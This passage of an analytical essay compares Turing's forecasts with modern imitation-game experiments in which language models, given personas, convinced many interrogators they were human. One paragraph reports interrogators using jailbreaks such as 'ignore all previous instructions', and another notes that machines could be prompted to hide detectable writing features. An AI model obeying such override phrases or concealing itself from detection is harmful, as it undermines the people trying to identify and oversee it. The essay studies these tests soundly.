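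Shah and Warwick (2010), in *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests*, turn the forecast in Turing's 1950 paper into a pass mark. They describe deceiving 30 per cent of a panel of human judges as Turing's criterion, and cite the page that contains the forecast. The "buzzing" in their title comes from the 1952 broadcast, but they do not mention his forecast of at least 100 years.

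HowStuffWorks appears to have merged the two forecasts. It reports that when Turing published the test in 1950, he was confident that a machine would win "within 50 to 100 years". This counts the hundred years from 1950 instead of 1952 and treats them as a maximum, although Turing gave them as a minimum. If a machine first stood a chance in the unrestricted game in 2040, that would fall within the range HowStuffWorks reports, but at least twelve years earlier than Turing told Newman to expect.

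## Imitation games played with and without limits

The fifty-year forecast would have come true if, by about 2000, it had been possible to program a computer that average interrogators mistook for the human in at least 30 per cent of five-minute games. One good experiment could have confirmed the forecast, but it is harder to prove wrong, because such a program may have been possible even if nobody wrote it.

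In 1952, Turing forecast that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to have a real chance in an unrestricted imitation game, so a single such machine before 2052 would refute him. The forecast cannot be confirmed before then. A machine's failure in 2026 hardly supports it, since a better machine may succeed in 2027.

A fair reading of Newman's question is that, to have a real chance, the machine must win a good share of its games against interrogators who are trying to catch it and who usually catch weaker programs. An occasional win is not enough, because even ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, still fools some interrogators today, and Newman would probably not have counted that.

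### Five-minute games

The main public contest around 2000 was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019 with games of between 5 and 25 minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that no chatbot ever won the Loebner silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in a three-party game. That is well above the forecast's 30 per cent, so the lack of a winner doesn't show that the forecast failed.

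In 2014, fourteen years later than Turing's 1950 forecast had predicted, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33 per cent of the judges in five-minute games that it was human. The organisers of the event, held for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, treated the forecast as a pass mark and announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues object that this may have made the judges more tolerant of its poor conversation. Turing did allow tricks in 1952, but judges would not expect a boy writing in a foreign language to discuss the scansion of a sonnet, so the persona let the chatbot avoid much of the questioning Turing had in mind.

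Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, achieved much stronger results. In March 2025, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen released *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which reported three-party games where a machine did better than the people it played against. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in May 2026 and added a longer game.

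The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and one to a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. The median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

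Some of the models received a plain prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. After 1,023 games, interrogators had chosen the machine as the human at these rates:

| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
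|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

These games met the conditions of the 1950 forecast: typed conversation on any subject, two respondents, ordinary interrogators and five minutes. Four of the six machines were mistaken for the human in more than 30 per cent of games overall, two of them without a persona. This came a quarter of a century after Turing's date, and the machines used far more storage than he expected. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters of the LLaMa model take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times what Turing allowed.

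Prolific interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 20 of 73 games (27 per cent), not far below Turing's 30 per cent, although the original program dates from 1966 and needs only a tiny fraction of 10⁹ bits. Some of them chose it because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators in 2000 had not met polite, fluent chatbots and would have had less reason to make that mistake, so the score is a poor guide to how ELIZA would have done then.

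GPT-4.5's 73 per cent raises a different problem, since a perfect imitation should score 50. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that when a machine outperforms people, something is wrong with the experiment. They were writing about an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, but the point applies here too. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can seem more human than most of them. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that interrogators were comparing each witness with their own idea of a human. Whichever side is right, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games, so it stood a chance in them.

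Two-party games come closer to the rules of 1952. Jones, Bergen and two colleagues reported one, also with five-minute conversations, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025). Interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 per cent of the time. They judged real people to be human only 71 per cent of the time, an error to be expected of a suspicious jury, but GPT-4o still did well. Given this result, Turing's forecast of at least 100 years can still be right only if Newman meant a longer interview or harder questions.

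### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen then tripled the time to 15 minutes for their third experiment. In it, 205 people from Prolific played 396 full-length games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen gave the same persona to GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

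Temtsin and colleagues point out that interrogators came closer to 50 per cent accuracy in the longer game than in five minutes, and ask whether a still longer game would reverse the outcome. The drop from 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 to 59 per cent for GPT-5 doesn't show whether it would, because the model changed along with the time. LLaMa is a better comparison. Its rate among Prolific interrogators fell from 65 per cent in five minutes to 56 per cent in fifteen, but with only about 140 or 150 games of each length, the difference could be due to chance.

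ELIZA's rate among the same kind of interrogators fell from 27 to 17 per cent. If interrogators detected it at random moments and at a steady rate, as in the calculation in the previous section, the figure should have fallen to about 8 per cent. The samples are small, but one plausible reason for a slower fall is that an interrogator who believes machines are always polite won't correct that belief by talking to ELIZA for another ten minutes.

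### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues, including Proudfoot, tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions exactly, and first released their results in 2025. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, an interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one connected to a human in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. There was no time limit, and the interrogator ended the game by sticking a note marked "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. Each participant played only once, after a practice session. The researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy, following Turing's 1952 rule against experts.

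They also played the game between a man and a woman, which almost nobody else has done. In 37 games of each kind, the men fooled the interrogator 21 times (57 per cent) and GPT-4-Turbo did so once (3 per cent). Copeland and Proudfoot hold that a machine must match the men's success rate to pass. By that standard, GPT-5's 59 per cent in San Diego's fifteen-minute games would just pass, although the comparison mixes different interrogators and conditions.

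The games with the machine took 14 minutes on average, and those between a man and a woman took 24. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why machines did well in other experiments.

An experiment in Finland in May 2026 also had no time limit but ended very differently. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had people question ChatGPT 5.2 and another participant in Finnish about anything they liked. The researchers had predicted that the model would fail, because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Somalis raised in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

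The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 (47 per cent) identified the human correctly and 16 (44 per cent) mistook the machine for the human. The researchers counted the other 3 as undecided because those judges had marked their choice as uncertain. The sample is too small to show that the model was indistinguishable from a person, but it does show that the model could fool a substantial share of judges, probably between 30 and 60 per cent.

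This experiment comes closest of them all to the game Newman asked about, with ordinary judges, free choice of questions and no time limit. But the long playing times overstate how much questioning took place, because every participant was answering someone else's questions while acting as a judge, and had to write down a reason after each pair of answers. The judges asked only about five questions each, fewer than the interrogators in San Diego could put to each witness in 15 minutes.

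The set-up also helped the machine. The software gave the model the length of the human's answer so it could write one about as long, and both answers appeared at the same time. In a real match, the machine would have to set the length and timing of its replies itself. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they don't know how much matching the lengths affected the result.

### Time limit, model or prompt

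In games without a time limit, GPT-4-Turbo won 3 per cent and ChatGPT 5.2 won 44 per cent. The lack of a time limit therefore can't be the whole reason GPT-4-Turbo did so badly. The table compares GPT-4-Turbo's games with other three-party games.

| Experiment | Model and prompt | Time | Machine taken for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o, plain | 5 minutes | 21% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, student | No limit (mean 14 minutes) | 3% |
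| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, plain | 5 minutes | 7% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 5 minutes | 29% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, persona | No limit (30 to 100 minutes) | 44% |

Models of GPT-4's generation did badly even in short games. GPT-4o with a plain prompt lost 79 per cent of its five-minute games, and Temtsin and colleagues describe another experiment, with seven-minute games, in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten. In their own games, which had no time limit, interrogators were right 97 per cent of the time. Removing the limit may have made the machine easier to catch, but its success rate was already low. They found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, but this is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because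 interrogators made only one mistake in 37 games.

The prompt was probably a handicap too. It told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the university and to answer in formal language of up to two sentences, but to make frequent grammatical errors. It also asked for a delay before each answer, which only the chat software could provide. In the three-party game, GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when only the prompt changed. GPT-4o scored 21 per cent with a plain prompt in the same game and 77 per cent with a persona in the two-party game, though some of that difference comes from the form of the game.

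Rahimov and colleagues tested one model in two settings to measure the effect of a stricter game. In the simple one, a person chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the enhanced one, a tester had five minutes with a human and the model side by side, after a quiz on the instructions, and both humans earned a bonus if the tester was right. When the model had a persona, accuracy rose from 44 per cent (18 of 41) in the simple setting to 71 per cent (22 of 31) in the enhanced one. Without a persona, it rose from 68 per cent (28 of 41) to 93 per cent (27 of 29).

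The stricter game was clearly harder for the machine, but the time, the second respondent and the money all changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The partner in the simple game was also always a machine, so a tester who distrusted everyone would have scored 100 per cent. Llama 3.2 1B is also very small, with roughly a billion parameters against 405 billion for the large LLaMa. It needs perhaps twenty times the storage in Turing's forecast, which makes it the closest of the modern models to the machine he described. With a persona, it fooled 29 per cent of testers in five minutes, almost exactly his figure.

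The model's generation also affects the result, independently of how long the test lasts and whether it allows conversation. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. On a scale where zero means guessing, people's ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5, which is still better than chance. The study had 3,824 human judges across all its experiments, but it meets few of Turing's conditions because they read single answers and could not ask questions. It does suggest that results from GPT-4's generation are a poor guide to how later models would perform.

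Some people credit the researchers who write the prompts, because the models need a persona. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. The Finnish experiment weakens this objection. Segersven and Henttonen described the test to the model and asked it to write the prompt, to which they added only the instruction about length. The model proposed an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone, forgets details and avoids lists.

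### Expert interrogators and longer games

None of this tests the hardest reading of Newman's question, in which an expert helps to write the questions. Most interrogators ask easy questions. Of San Diego's five-minute games, 61 per cent included small talk and only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that the interrogators who used these tactics may have been better interrogators anyway.

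The Finnish judges often trusted a misleading clue. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 judgements, only 2 of which were correct. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. In an earlier test with rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, a model got the facts and slang right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. Judges with relevant experience can apparently find questions that people without it would miss.

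GPT-5's answers also differed from human ones in features such as punctuation and typing errors. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on such features, and it told the two apart with 92.5 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 was much better than people at the same task. A jury trained to look for such features might therefore catch a machine that ordinary jurors miss, at least until someone prompts or trains the machine to hide these differences.

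Vision is another possible weakness, and Turing left it out when he estimated the storage a machine would need to play against a blind man. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and estimating colours. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The study is unusually broad, but most of its tasks are not conversations, and some of the systems are old. Its 2022 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, lists image-captioning programs that predate GPT-4.

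Very long games are rare. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the existing evidence comes from conversations of a few minutes with strangers who had no special reason to be adversarial. The next steps Jones and Bergen propose are games of an hour or several hours, expert interrogators, and rewards for being right.

A 2002 bet set rules for such a game. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview the machine and three human witnesses, for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four respondents by how human they seem, and the machine must do at least as well as two of the people. Two hours with one respondent is longer than any game in the Finnish experiment. If Kurzweil wins, a machine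 will have passed at least 23 years before the earliest date Turing gave Newman, and its success could not be attributed to a five-minute limit or a small number of questions.
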